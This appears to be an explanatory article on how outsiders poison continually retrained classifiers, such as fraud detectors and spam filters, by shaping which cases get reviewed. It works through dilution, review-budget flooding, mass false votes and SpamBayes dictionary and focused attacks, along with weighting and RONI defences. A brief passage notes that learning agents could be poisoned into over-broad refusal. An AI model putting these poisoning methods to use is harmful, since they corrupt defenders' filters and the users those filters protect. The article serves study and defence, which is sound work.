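# How attackers steer deployed learning systems by shaping which cases people label

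## How a deployed system learns from reviewed cases

Many machine-learning systems keep learning after they go into service. A spam filter, card-fraud detector or malware scanner sorts a continuous flow of inputs, people label a small share of them, and engineers use those labels as new training data. Some language models and software agents now learn in a similar way from their users. Anyone can send mail or attempt a payment, so some inputs come from the people the system is meant to stop, and what they send affects which cases people check. An outsider can therefore influence what the system learns without breaking into it. This can happen even when every label is correct, because correct labels on an unrepresentative set of cases can still teach the system a false general rule. Security researchers use the term "poisoning" for changing what a model learns by influencing its training data.

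### The loop in a fraud filter

Operators retrain these systems because the inputs change. Customers change their habits, and fraudsters and malware writers drop methods that have stopped working. Such change, whether in the inputs or in how they relate to the correct labels, is called concept drift. According to *Trident* (2026), the most common remedy in malware detection is to have experts periodically label a selection of new samples and engineers retrain the detector on them.

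Card fraud detection illustrates the whole loop. *Credit Card Fraud Detection* (Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues, 2017) described a system modelled on the one that the researchers' industrial partner uses every day. The process starts with an event, in this case a request to pay by card. Automatic checks on the PIN, balance and spending limit, together with hand-written blocking rules, refuse the plainly bad requests and let the rest through. The stream is the sequence of events that reaches the system, including hostile ones.

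A model then scores each authorised payment by estimating the probability that it is fraudulent. It uses the details of the payment and some facts about the card's history, such as average spending and the location of the last purchases.

Next, a selection rule determines which few cases a person sees. In *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection*, Carcillo, Le Borgne and colleagues (2018) worked with 12 million transactions from the payments company Worldline, roughly 200,000 a day, of which about 0.2% were fraudulent. They set the review budget, the number of cards investigators could check, at 100 a day. The simplest rule ranks the day's payments by score and selects the top k as alerts, where k is the budget.

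A reviewer, in this case a professional investigator, calls the cardholder and labels the payment genuine or fraudulent. One call can yield several labels, since the investigator goes through all the recent payments on the card. Investigators return labels throughout the day, but the operator usually retrains the model only once, in the evening, when enough labels have come in.

Payments that nobody reviews also end up in the training data. Some cardholders dispute a charge weeks later, and the operator records a fraud. If enough days pass without a dispute, the operator labels the payment genuine by default. A fraud that investigators never saw and the cardholder never noticed is therefore labeled genuine, so the training data can contain wrong labels even when every reviewer was right. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues trained one model on the investigators' recent answers and another on the older,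 complete record, then averaged the two scores. The investigators' answers are more recent but cover only payments that already looked risky, so a model trained on them alone may be imprecise on ordinary payments, which are the vast majority.

*When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (Deng, 2026) describes a common arrangement with two thresholds. The system automatically approves cases with low scores, blocks those with high scores, and abstains on the middle band, which it leaves to people. Labels then come mainly from the middle band, and they come late. Deng proved that statistics alone cannot close this gap. Nobody has yet seen the true labels of the cases the system decides by itself today, and the records so far could be exactly the same whether all of those decisions are right or all are wrong. No procedure can guarantee a low error rate from those records without some assumption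 about how fast the labels may change, and an adversary has a strong incentive to violate that assumption.

### Batch retraining and online updating

The fraud filter learns in batches. Labels accumulate, and the operator then trains a new model on the enlarged set. *Label-efficient Training Updates for Malware Detection over Time* (Minnei, Manca and colleagues, 2026) describes the same cycle for malware detectors as a recursion. At step t the detector has a labelled training set D(t), and a new unlabelled batch U(t) arrives. Experts label a selected part of U(t), and D(t+1) is D(t) plus those new examples. In such work each step is often a month, and the labelling budgets are small. *CITADEL* (2025), a study of Android malware detection, covers budgets of 50, 100, 200 and 400 labels a month. Some operators keep the full history, while others use a sliding window that drops the oldest examples,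 eventually including an attacker's.

An online learner has no such pauses. *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) uses the term for systems that train continuously on a stream. Online learners adapt faster, but the paper warns that continuous training may make attacks on learning easier, because the model changes all the time by design, an adversary can shape the change, and a gradual push may be hard to tell from ordinary drift. Batch retraining gives the defender a chance to test the new model before it replaces the old one. It also means that hostile examples have to arrive before the retraining date to have any effect. Neither gives much protection if the operator retrains every night on whatever data came in and doesn't test the new model.

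### Active learning and the margin

In active learning, a model helps choose which cases people label, using a selection rule called an acquisition function or query strategy. *Active Learning Literature Survey* (Settles, 2009) distinguishes two settings that matter for deployed systems. In the stream-based setting, cases arrive one at a time and the system decides immediately whether to request a label, for instance by comparing a usefulness score with a threshold. *Active Learning for Biodiversity Monitoring* (2026) gives the example of a recording device in the field. In the pool-based setting, the system first gathers a large collection, ranks all of it and requests labels for the best candidates. Minnei and colleagues preferred this setting for malware because analysts collect suspicious files continuously and study a few of them offline.

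Carcillo and colleagues used "pool-based" only for a fixed collection and called their own method streaming because new transactions come in every day. By Settles's definition, their filter does pool-based selection on a new pool each day. For an attacker, the name matters less than whether the system ranks cases or applies a threshold. When the system ranks cases, a hostile case has to outrank others from the same day, so its chance of review depends on what else is in the pool. With a threshold, a case qualifies on its own score, and if nothing caps the number of qualifying cases, an attacker can create as much review work as the stream can carry.

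The most common selection rule is uncertainty sampling, which picks the cases on which the model is least sure. One way to measure this is the margin, the difference between the two highest class confidences:

m(x) = p₁(x) − p₂(x)

Suppose a mail filter gives one message a confidence of 0.52 for spam and 0.48 for legitimate mail. The margin between them is 0.04, so the message goes to a reviewer. Another message gets 0.95 and 0.05, a margin of 0.90, and the filter classifies it without review. With two classes the margin equals |2p − 1|, where p is the confidence in either class, so choosing the smallest margin means choosing the confidence nearest to 0.5. Two other popular measures, the lowest top confidence and the highest entropy (a measure of how evenly the model spreads its confidence), then give the same ranking. With three classes the rankings can differ. Confidences of 0.49, 0.48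 and 0.03 have a margin of 0.01, while confidences of 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30 have a margin of 0.10. Margin sampling selects the first case, and the other two measures select the second.

Uncertainty sampling can greatly reduce the labelling a classifier needs. Settles drew 400 points from two overlapping clusters and trained a simple classifier on 30 of them. Its accuracy was 0.7 when the 30 were chosen at random and 0.9 when they were chosen by uncertainty sampling. On a real task, telling baseball posts from hockey posts, accuracy after 30 labels was 0.730 with random selection and 0.810 with uncertainty sampling. Minnei and colleagues combined active learning with automatic labels for cases where the detector was already confident. This cut expert labelling by up to 90%, with detection comparable to full labelling.

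The savings shrink or vanish when the interesting class is rare. *Prioritize, Don't Decide* (2026), an audit of a tool that sorts CVs for a committee, simulated four ways of choosing which CVs to label. Under uncertainty sampling, the committee had to screen 81.7% of the pool to find 95% of the relevant CVs, against 69.1% under random choice and 65.3% with no labels at all. Over six budgets from 12 to 120 labels, uncertainty sampling picked only one top-tier CV. The same problem arises in fraud detection, where Carcillo and colleagues found that only 0.35% of the cases scored between 0.49 and 0.51 were frauds, compared with 61.9% of those scored above 0.99. Diverting five of the 100 daily checks to uncertain or random cases did not improve detection over checking only the highest-risk cases. Adding 1,000 random unreviewed transactions to the training set each day as "genuine" raised precision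 by 5.84%, but this gain depends on fraud being rare among unchecked transactions.

Dal Pozzolo and colleagues argued that investigators would ignore requests to check payments that were informative but probably genuine. Selecting the highest-risk payments for review is therefore the realistic rule for many fraud teams, though it covers a narrower range of cases. *Machine learning for journal entry testing* (2026), a study of anomaly detection in company ledgers, reports that an adaptive review protocol found about 17 to 49 more anomalies per 100 reviews than its fixed starting ranking. On a public test ledger, however, the anomalies found and labelled in each run were concentrated in a single marked group, so the model got better at finding the kind it had already found.

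### What an attacker may want, and what an attacker can do

In 2006, Barreno and colleagues classified attacks on learning systems along three axes, and much later work builds on their scheme. The first axis is influence. A causative attack changes what the model learns by altering its training data, while an exploratory attack leaves the model unchanged and looks for inputs it already gets wrong. The second axis is the kind of harm. An integrity attack makes the system accept something harmful, such as a fraudulent payment. An availability attack now usually means one that makes the system reject so many legitimate cases that it is of little use, though the 2006 definition also included floods of missed intrusions. The third axis is specificity, which ranges from a targeted attack on one message or merchant to an indiscriminate attack on a broad class.

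In *The security of machine learning* (2010), Barreno, Nelson and colleagues imagined a spammer who plans to send the pitch "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" Before the campaign, the spammer sends harmless messages that contain the same words in another order. A filter that only counts words cannot tell the two apart, so if it retrains on the harmless version, it may let the pitch through. This causative integrity attack is targeted if the spammer has one message to deliver, and closer to indiscriminate if any of many variants would do. In a causative availability attack, the spammer instead fills spam with words from ordinary business mail, so that the filter learns to associate those words with spam and blocks real correspondence. If the spammer only disguises the wording until the existing filter misses it, the attack is exploratory, because it does not change what the filter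 has learned.

The US standards agency's current taxonomy, NIST (2025), keeps the categories of integrity and availability, adds privacy, and lists the capabilities each attack needs. One entry, "label limit", covers attackers who can insert training examples but cannot choose their labels. Poisoning under this limit is usually called clean-label poisoning. The plainer term "correct-label attack" fits the cases here, where every label is right and the attacker manipulates only the choice or content of the examples.

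The attacker is an outsider who can submit inputs through the ordinary channel, such as by sending mail, making payments or uploading files, but cannot alter the model, its code or the stored training data, or tell an investigator what to write. Barreno and colleagues considered it reasonable to assume that attackers cannot control the labels where people label the training data carefully by hand. They also assumed that the attacker knows the learning algorithm, which is standard caution in security work. Attackers vary in how much they know about the model's current state. They can learn something from a refused payment, and malware writers often submit early versions of their programs to public scanning services and revise them until nothing raises an alarm. The attacker can also act both before and after the model is updated, as a backdoor requires. The attacker first gets the model to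 associate a pattern, called the trigger, with a harmless verdict, and later puts the trigger into a harmful input.

Such an outsider has four ways to influence learning.

- Change the mix of the stream. A fraudster makes many small, honest purchases with some unusual feature in common. No one disputes them, they enter the training data as genuine, and the feature starts to look safe.
- Get chosen cases reviewed. The attacker builds inputs that the selection rule will favour, with a high score or a small margin according to the rule. If ten of the 100 cards checked in a day belong to the attacker, and each made one payment, then 0.005% of the day's transactions account for a tenth of the reviewed cards.
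- Keep cases from review. A fraud that scores as confidently genuine never reaches an investigator and so produces no correction. If the cardholder also misses it, the default label counts in the attacker's favour.
- Take up the review budget. Harmless payments that look suspicious fill the 100 places and push real frauds down the list. The damage can outlast the flood, because investigators who see too many false alarms may begin to ignore alerts.

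Changing the mix of inputs works against any system that trains on its own stream, while the other methods exploit the selection rule or the scarcity of reviewers. If reviewers drew their cases purely at random, an attacker's expected share of the reviews would equal the attacker's share of the stream, and a few well-made inputs would have very little effect. An early paper, *Adversarial Active Learning* (Miller, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2014), argues that security needs active learning more than most fields do because constant attempts at evasion create a constant need for new labels. It adds that active learning introduces new weaknesses and amplifies some that ordinary learning already has.

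When a system learns from user feedback, attackers can supply the labels themselves. Settles mentioned the "spam" button as a source of free labels, but the person who presses it may be the spammer. In *Spam or ham?*, Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues (2011) studied four months of voting data from a large webmail provider and described spammers whose bots used compromised accounts to vote "not spam" on incoming spam. Gmail faced the same tactic years later. In *Attacks against machine learning*, Bursztein (2018) counted at least four large attempts to skew its filter through mass reports between the end of November 2017 and early 2018. In these attacks, the attacker supplies both the case and the label, and no investigator's daily quota limits the number of labels.

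## How correct labels can teach a wrong rule

An outsider who cannot touch the labels can still change which events arrive and which of them people review. Let x stand for the recorded features of an event, p(x) for the distribution of events in the stream, and s(x) for the chance that a reviewer labels an event with those features. The labelled data then follow the distribution

q(x) = p(x)s(x) / ∫ p(u)s(u) du

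The denominator only makes the probabilities add up to one, so q(x) is proportional to p(x)s(x). If one kind of event makes up 1% of the stream and reviewers check it 20 times as often as everything else, it makes up about 17% of the labelled data. Kilbertus, Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues used the same formula for loans in *Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions* (2019), where s is the chance that the bank lends and so finds out whether the applicant repays. Econometricians call the problem sample selection bias, and *Learning and evaluating classifiers under sample selection bias* (2004) restated it in machine-learning terms.

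Selection on x alone leaves the labels accurate. At any single value of x, the harmful share is the same among reviewed and unreviewed events. But a model treats similar events alike instead of learning each value of x separately. The resulting rule is a compromise between them, and errors on one kind of event count for more when that kind is more common in the training data. Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, point out that a model trained on actively selected cases therefore minimises the wrong quantity. If reviewers label a fixed fraction of the pool, even an unlimited number of labels does not guarantee the best model.

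### Diluting a region of the stream

Suppose a filter treats a group of similar events as one region, and blocks the region if more than 20% of its labelled events were harmful. The region holds 300 labelled events from other senders, and 90 of them (30%) were harmful, so the filter blocks it. Reviewers check what the filter blocks. An attacker sends 600 harmless events with the same features. Reviewers correctly label them all harmless, and the harmful share falls to 90 in 900, or 10%. After the next retraining, the filter stops blocking the region, and the attacker starts sending harmful events with those features.

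The 10% accurately describes the events so far, but it fails as a forecast because the person who sent most of them also decides what to send next.

The attacker in this example sent more harmless events than necessary. With N existing events, a harmful share h and a blocking threshold t, it takes N(h/t − 1) harmless events to bring the share down to the threshold. Here that is 150 events. This number grows with N, so rarely used regions take fewer events to dilute. If the region had held ten events, three of them harmful, adding five harmless ones would have been enough.

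To undo the damage after the 600 harmless events, reviewers would have to label 113 new harmful ones to bring the share back above 20%. If the system retrains in batches, every harmful event sent before the next retraining gets through, regardless of what the reviewers find.

An attacker can also distort the labelled data without adding any events. Suppose the attacker sent the 90 harmful events in the original 300 and worded them so that the selection rule gave them low priority. Reviewers check half of the 210 harmless events and one in ten of the harmful ones. They label 105 events harmless and 9 harmful, so only 7.9% of the labelled events are harmful, and the filter stops blocking. This works only if the selection rule uses details that the filter ignores when it groups the events into one region.

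### Weighting by the chance of review

Survey statisticians have long corrected for uneven sampling by weighting each sampled case by the inverse of its chance of selection. Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford (2008), in *Importance Weighted Active Learning*, built a learning method on this idea. As each event t arrives, the system sets a chance of review s(t) and makes a random draw. Let Q(t) be 1 if the draw sends the event to a reviewer and 0 if it does not. The estimated loss of a rule h, meaning its average error over T events, is

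L̂(h) = (1/T) Σ [Q(t)/s(t)] · loss(h(x(t)), y(t))

The estimate is right on average because Q(t) averages s(t), so Q(t)/s(t) averages 1. Each event therefore counts once on average, however likely it was to be reviewed. In the disguise example, the 105 harmless labels each get a weight of 2 and the 9 harmful ones each get a weight of 10. The weighted totals are 210 and 90, which brings the harmful share back to 30%.

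The same correction does nothing against dilution. Suppose each of the 900 events has a one-in-three chance of review. Reviewers label about 300 of them, 30 of which are harmful, and every label gets a weight of 3. The estimate is 90 harmful events in 900, which is correct for the stream as the attacker has altered it. Beygelzimer and colleagues proved that their method converges to the best available rule for the distribution that generates the stream, but the attacker has already changed that distribution. Their proof also assumes the distribution is fixed, but this attacker changes it as soon as the filter retrains.

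Knowing how the stream looked before the attack would not help, because the added events have the same features as the old ones. Any weight based on features multiplies the 90 and the 900 by the same factor. To get back to 30%, the operator would need something that separates the attacker's events from everyone else's, such as a reliable record of who sent them.

Weighting limits what an attacker gains by attracting reviewers' attention. With correct weights, an attacker's events count, on average, in proportion to their share of the stream. If an attacker makes 0.005% of the day's payments but draws a tenth of the day's reviews, the attacker's reviewed payments carry about 0.005% of the total weight.

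### What weighting requires and what it costs

Every event needs a known, nonzero chance of review. A rule that always picks the 100 riskiest payments gives every other payment no chance, and weighting the labels that were collected cannot correct for the missing ones. Farquhar and colleagues showed that the estimated loss is then too low, on average, by exactly the amount that the excluded cases contribute to the true average. If a filter made all its mistakes on cases that could never reach a reviewer, its estimated loss would be zero.

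Operators can meet the requirement by picking at random some of the time, or by turning priority scores into probabilities. A further adjustment is necessary when the system draws from a fixed pool, since each case leaves the pool once it has a label. Farquhar and colleagues showed that simple inverse weights are then biased, and derived a replacement. For the m-th of M labels from a pool of N cases, where q is the chance with which the rule picked that case from those remaining, the weight is

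v(m) = 1 + [(N − M)/(N − m)] · [1/((N − m + 1)q) − 1]

If the rule picks uniformly at random, q equals 1/(N − m + 1) and every weight is 1.

Weighted estimates are noisy when the chance of review is low. Suppose a region contains 90 harmful events and each has a 50% chance of review. The weighted estimate of their number has a standard deviation of about 9. If the chance is 1%, the standard deviation is about 94, which is more than the number of events, and the estimate would usually be 0, 100 or 200. Beygelzimer and colleagues proved a general bound on the error that is proportional to 1/s_min, where s_min is the smallest chance of review the system allows. Halving s_min doubles the bound, and offsetting that increase takes four times as many events.

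Pinterest uses this kind of weighting every day to measure how much of what its users see breaks its rules. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that draws items with a probability proportional to their views times a risk score, plus a small constant that keeps every item reachable. A language model, which the company checks against human judgments, supplies the labels. To track the noise, the team reports an effective sample size, the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. If 99 labels have a weight of 1 and one has a weight of 100, the effective sample size is about 4. An attacker whose event received that one label would strongly influence that day's estimate, even though the average over many days would be fair.

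The case for weighting is weaker when labels are used to train a filter than when they are used for measurement, as in Pinterest's system. Farquhar and colleagues found that removing the selection bias helped simple models such as linear regression but could be useless or even harmful for neural networks, where the bias sometimes improved performance on new data. That result concerns selection rules meant to help the model, so it gives no reason to expect the same benefit from a bias that an attacker chose.

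### When only one decision produces labels

Many systems get feedback on only one of their two possible decisions. Helmbold, Littlestone and Long (1992), in *Apple tasting and nearly one-sided learning*, studied a learner that accepts or rejects each item and receives feedback only when it accepts. The name comes from sorting apples by taste, where the sorter never learns whether the apples thrown away untasted were rotten. Raman, Subedi and colleagues (2023), in *Apple Tasting*, give the example of a spam filter whose users never look in the spam folder.

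In an extreme case, exactly one sender is legitimate and everyone else sends spam. A filter that got feedback on every message could start by blocking everything and correct itself after blocking one legitimate message. Without feedback on blocked mail, it would block that sender forever unless it delivered some suspected spam as a test. If it delivers each suspected message with probability e, then over T messages it delivers at most about eT pieces of spam and loses about 1/e legitimate messages before it discovers the error. The total, eT + 1/e, is smallest when e = 1/√T, which makes it 2√T. For 10,000 messages, that means testing one in a hundred and making up to about 200 mistakes.

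The general result of Helmbold and colleagues has the same form. They start with a learner that gets full feedback and makes at most M₊ wrong acceptances and M₋ wrong rejections. They convert it into one that learns only from accepted items and makes at most M₊ + 2√(T·M₋) mistakes on average. This holds even if an adversary picks every item, as long as some rule available to the learner labels all the items correctly. Raman and colleagues proved that for some problems, including the single legitimate sender, the number of mistakes grows at least in proportion to √T under any method. In the opposite problem, a single spammer among legitimate senders, the filter makes only one mistake, because it delivers everything until it has delivered one spam message.

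A filter can choose its tests without randomness. *Deterministic Apple Tasting* (Chase and Mehalel, 2024) constructs a deterministic learner with a mistake bound only slightly worse than √T. A simple fixed schedule is riskier, because an attacker who knows that the filter tests every hundredth message can choose what to put in that position. Practical filters may also need fewer tests than the theory prescribes. Sculley (2007) found that one-sided feedback can severely impair standard online learners, but that the apple-tasting conversion may request more labels than it needs to perform well. Sculley used active learning to reduce the number.

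Economists and statisticians call a closely related difficulty the selective labels problem. *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017) used the example of bail, where a court learns whether a defendant would return for trial only if the judge releases the defendant. Judges may act on things they notice in court that never enter the record, in which case the true chance of release cannot be determined from the records. According to *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026), exact estimates require assuming that, among people with the same recorded features, the decision does not depend on the outcome and everyone had some real chance of either decision.

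Collecting more data of the same kind does not solve the problem. Kilbertus and colleagues simulated a bank that wants at least 70% of its loans repaid and starts by lending only to applicants above a chosen credit score. Even with 10,000 sampled applicants for each starting score, the model learned from repayments was essentially useless when the bank started at 650 or higher. The researchers also proved that a bank can stay too strict forever if it applies a fixed cut-off and changes its model only when the model makes an error on the training data. Its approved customers repay as predicted, so it never sees an error.

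*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) describes a bank whose loan applicants would all repay. 90% of them belong to one group and 10% to another. The bank's model has a single adjustable number, and raising it makes the small group look safer and the large group riskier. With data on everyone, the best setting is zero, which treats both groups alike. But if the number starts even slightly above zero, the bank lends only to the small group and sees only repayments, and retraining pushes the number to its maximum. The model then predicts, with as much confidence as its form allows, that everyone in the large group will default, even though every label it received was correct. A more flexible model could have learned that everyone repays, so the error comes partly from the model's form. The paper proposes keeping rejected applicants in the training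 data and assuming the worst outcome within a plausible range for each. In a simulated lending task, this performed almost as well as training with complete labels, but someone has to supply the range.

The payments company Stripe ran into this problem with a deployed fraud model. In *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, Manapat recounted that a model retrained after a year of blocking did much worse than its predecessor, because the training data lacked the fraud that the first model had stopped. The solution was to let through a small random share of the payments the model would have blocked, and to weight them by the inverse of that share. At a rate of 5%, each one counts as 20. In an invented example, the model flags 100,000 payments for blocking, the system lets 5,000 of them through, and 4,000 of those turn out to be fraudulent. The estimate is 80,000 frauds among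 the flagged payments. If another 10,000 frauds scored too low for blocking, the model catches about 89% of all fraud. Manapat recommended letting through more payments near the blocking threshold and very few of the most obvious frauds, because each test costs money.

Stripe saw outcomes only for payments it allowed. Police patrols leave the opposite gap in the data, since officers discover crime only where they go. Ensign (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, modelled software that sends patrols to areas with many recorded crimes. The patrols record more crime there, and the software sends them back, regardless of the true crime rates. Reports from residents weaken the loop but do not remove it. User complaints may also only partly substitute for reviews, since Dobi and colleagues found only a weak correlation between confirmed user reports and the measured amount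 of rule-breaking content.

Which attacks last depends on which events get labeled. If reviewers check only blocked events, dilution lasts, because once the filter stops blocking the region, reviewers stop looking there and never produce the 113 harmful labels that would reverse the decision. If only events the filter lets through get labeled, the 600 harmless events have no effect, because the filter blocks them and nobody labels them. Such a filter is more exposed to availability attacks, though. Once an attacker has got it to block a region full of legitimate mail, no messages from that region are delivered, so no labels reveal the mistake. Random checks of both blocked and allowed events would supply the missing evidence, but slowly. In the Worldline data, where about 0.2% of payments were fraudulent, 100 random checks a day would find roughly one fraud every five days.

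## Spam filters trained on attackers' mail

While dilution makes a harmful kind of event look safe, the causative availability attack described earlier uses spam full of ordinary words to make legitimate mail look like spam. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008) tried this on SpamBayes, an open-source filter with more than 700,000 downloads, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*. The attack messages are unsolicited mail from a stranger, so people are right to mark them as spam, but the filter still learns an over-broad rule from those labels. Agents that learn when to refuse could also learn an over-broad rule this way.

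Spammers would have a reason to make a filter hide real mail. If it hides enough, users will switch it off or search the spam folder for what they missed, and they see the advertisements either way. Nelson and colleagues also imagined a company that wants to keep a customer from seeing a rival's bid for a contract.

### How SpamBayes scores a message

SpamBayes breaks each message into tokens, which are mostly words but also include parts of web addresses and header lines. It notes whether a token occurs in a message and ignores repeats. Let a be the share of the spam training messages that contain the token w, and b the share of the legitimate ones. The token's raw score is

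P(w) = a / (a + b)

A token that occurs only in spam scores 1, and a token that occurs only in legitimate mail scores 0.

Suppose the training set has 5,000 spam messages and 5,000 legitimate ones. One word appears in 20 of the legitimate messages and in no spam, so its score is 0. An attacker then sends 100 spam messages that contain it. The word now appears in 100 of 5,100 spam messages, so a is 1.96%, while b is still 20/5,000, or 0.4%, and the score rises to about 0.83. For a more common word that appears in 500 legitimate messages, b is 10%, and the same 100 attack messages raise the score to only about 0.16. The attack therefore works best on rarer words, such as surnames, product names and technical terms.

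SpamBayes also pulls every score towards 0.5, so that a single message cannot settle a word's reputation. If n training messages contain the word, the smoothed score is

f(w) = (0.5 + n·P(w)) / (1 + n)

Smoothing gives a word that has occurred only once, in spam, a score of 0.75 instead of 1. It barely changes the 0.83 in the example above, where n is 120.

To judge a new message, the filter takes up to 150 of its tokens, choosing those with scores furthest from 0.5 and ignoring any between 0.4 and 0.6. It combines them with Fisher's method, a standard way to pool the results of independent statistical tests. With k tokens, the calculation is

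E_spam = 1 − F(−2 Σ ln f(w))

E_legit = 1 − F(−2 Σ ln(1 − f(w)))

I = (1 + E_spam − E_legit) / 2

where F is the cumulative chi-square distribution with 2k degrees of freedom. By default, the filter treats a message as legitimate if I is at most 0.15, as spam if I is above 0.9, and as "unsure" in between. Two tokens with scores of 0.83 are enough to make a message spam, since I comes to 0.91. If one token has 0.83 and the other 0.16, I is 0.49 and the filter is unsure.

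Each token's score depends only on the messages that contain it and on the total numbers of spam and legitimate messages. Adding a word to an attack message therefore doesn't weaken the message's effect on the other words, so an attacker generally does best by including every word that the victim's future mail might contain. Words left out of the attack get slightly less spam-like scores because they now appear in a smaller share of all spam.

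### The dictionary attack

An attacker who knows nothing about the victim except the language of their mail can put a whole dictionary into each message. Nelson and colleagues tested this on the TREC 2005 corpus, a public collection of 92,189 messages that combines mail from the energy company Enron with spam. They drew training sets of 10,000 messages, half of them spam, added attack messages, retrained the filter and tested it on messages it had not seen. They assumed that the attacker could write the body of a message but had little control over its headers, and that the victim was an organisation that pools its users' mail and retrains the filter perhaps once a week.

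With 101 attack messages, about 1% of the training set, the filter misclassified 36% of legitimate mail. The messages contained the 90,000 most frequent words from Usenet, an old network of discussion groups. *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments* (Nelson, 2010) reported a fuller set of experiments with the same number of attack messages. The filter misclassified 37% of legitimate mail when the attack used the 90,000 Usenet words, 19% when it used the 25,000 most common of them, and 18% when it used an English dictionary of 98,568 words. The Usenet lists were more effective for their size because they include slang and common misspellings. In a simulated attack with every possible token, the filter misclassified 96% of legitimate mail.

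These experiments count legitimate mail marked "unsure" as misclassified. That seems fair, since a user who has to search a folder of unsure messages saves little time, but it means that not all of the misclassified mail went to the spam folder.

The 1% figure also understates the attacker's share of the text, as Nelson and colleagues acknowledged, because dictionary messages are very long. At 204 attack messages, or 2%, the 90,000-word attack contained about 6.4 times as many tokens as the entire original training set, and the English dictionary attack contained 7 times as many. A 1% attack would add about half as many tokens, which is still roughly three-quarters of all the training text. With the 25,000-word list, 204 messages contained 1.8 times the original tokens. Nelson and colleagues argued that the number of messages is easier to notice than the number of tokens. That may be true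 for a person reading an inbox, but a program can check message length with very little computation.

An operator could refuse to train on very long messages. Fewer than 1% of the legitimate messages in the corpus had more than 5,000 tokens. Nelson objected that real mail may be longer, because the corpus lacks many of the original attachments, and that an attacker could split the dictionary over several messages. A length limit therefore wouldn't rule out the attack, but the attacker would have to send several times as many messages. Under a limit of 5,000 tokens, one copy of the English dictionary fills 20 messages, so 101 copies take about 2,000, or around a sixth of the enlarged training set. The 25,000-word Usenet list did about as much damage and would need only five messages per copy, or around 5% of the training set.

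Other filters, including BogoFilter and the learning component of SpamAssassin, use the same learning method. SpamAssassin combines its learned score with many hand-written rules, and Barreno (2008), in *Evaluating the Security of Machine Learning Algorithms*, expected that the attack's overall effect on SpamAssassin might be small.

### An attack on one expected message

The focused attack needs far less text. An attacker who expects a particular message, such as the rival's bid, sends spam containing words likely to appear in it: the names of the company, its products and its staff. Other people's mail is mostly unaffected, so nobody has much reason to suspect the filter.

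Nelson and colleagues picked 20 legitimate messages at random as targets and used a training inbox of 5,000 messages. The attacker had a fixed chance of guessing each token in a target correctly. With a 30% chance and 300 attack messages, the filter classified 60% of the targets differently than before. With a 50% chance and 100 attack messages, it misclassified the target 32% of the time.

Later versions of the experiment found a stronger effect. Barreno used an inbox of 10,000 messages and gave the attacker a fixed fraction of each target's tokens. When the attacker knew half of them, the filter changed its verdict on every target and put 75% in the spam folder. Nelson reported that when the attacker knew half the tokens, 101 attack messages were enough to make the filter misclassify the target more than 90% of the time. The difference is partly due to method. In the earlier experiment,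 the attacker guessed each token independently, so the fraction known varied by chance from target to target. The later experiments also excluded targets with 100 tokens or fewer, so their higher figures apply to longer messages.

### Testing messages before training on them

Nelson and colleagues proposed a defence called reject on negative impact, or RONI. For each candidate message, the operator trains one small filter without it and another with it, then compares their mistakes on a set of messages with known labels. If the candidate makes the filter noticeably worse, the operator leaves it out of the training data.

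In the first trial, the small filters were trained on 20 messages and tested on 50, and the researchers averaged the results over five random draws. Each dictionary message reduced the number of legitimate messages the filter correctly recognised by at least 6.8 on average, whereas ordinary spam reduced it by at most 4.4. A cut-off anywhere between those values caught all the attack messages and no ordinary ones. The trial included only 120 ordinary spam messages, so the separation might not be as clean on a larger sample.

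Nelson's dissertation tested a more careful version, which measures how much ordinary messages affect the filter and rejects any message whose effect is more than three standard deviations worse than the median. The training inboxes had about 1,000 messages, and attack mail made up 1%. The table shows the share of legitimate messages that the filter still classified correctly. For the focused attacks, the figures cover only the targets.

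| Attack | Without RONI | With RONI |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 95% |
| English dictionary | 66% | 95% |
| Usenet words | 47% | 95% |
| Every possible token | 4.6% | 95% |
| Focused, half the tokens known | 5.8% | 19% |
| Focused, all tokens known | 0% | 21% |

RONI rejected every dictionary message. It also rejected about 3% of ordinary mail, which slightly lowered accuracy on legitimate messages but raised the share of spam caught from 80% to 87%. Apparently, training on some ordinary messages hurts this filter more than it helps.

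RONI did poorly against the focused attack. It removed 7% of the attack messages when the attacker knew a tenth of the target message's tokens, and 25% when the attacker knew all of them. The attack targets a message that has not yet arrived, which may have little in common with the test messages. An operator who could add realistic bids to the test set would presumably do better, but would have to guess what the attacker wants to block.

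RONI has other drawbacks. The operator has to train and compare several filters for every new message. If a new kind of spam resembles legitimate mail, RONI may discard a user's correct report of it, which slows learning just when the filter needs to adapt. The method also needs an initial store of mail that attackers haven't contaminated. Nelson tested it against messages that each held a complete dictionary. If an attacker split the dictionary across several messages, each would do less harm and might pass, though the experiments don't show how many messages that would take.

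The second defence, the dynamic threshold, leaves the attack messages in the training set. An attack that raises the scores of legitimate mail tends to raise the scores of spam too, so the order of the messages may survive even when the usual limits of 0.15 and 0.9 no longer make sense. The operator trains a filter on half of the data, scores the other half, and for each possible threshold t calculates

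g(t) = (spam below t) / (spam below t + legitimate mail above t)

The lower limit goes where g is 0.05 and the upper where it is 0.95. A variant uses 0.10 and 0.90.

Under dictionary attack, the filter with the new limits never put legitimate mail in the spam folder, and it marked only a moderate amount as unsure. But it also marked almost all the spam as unsure, even when attack mail made up 1% of the training set, so the defence lost most of the filtering.

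### Which mail goes into training

How easily attack messages get into a spam filter's training set depends on how operators and users choose training mail. Many people train on everything they receive, using the filter's own verdicts as labels and correcting the mistakes they notice, so an attacker can get messages into the training set just by sending them.

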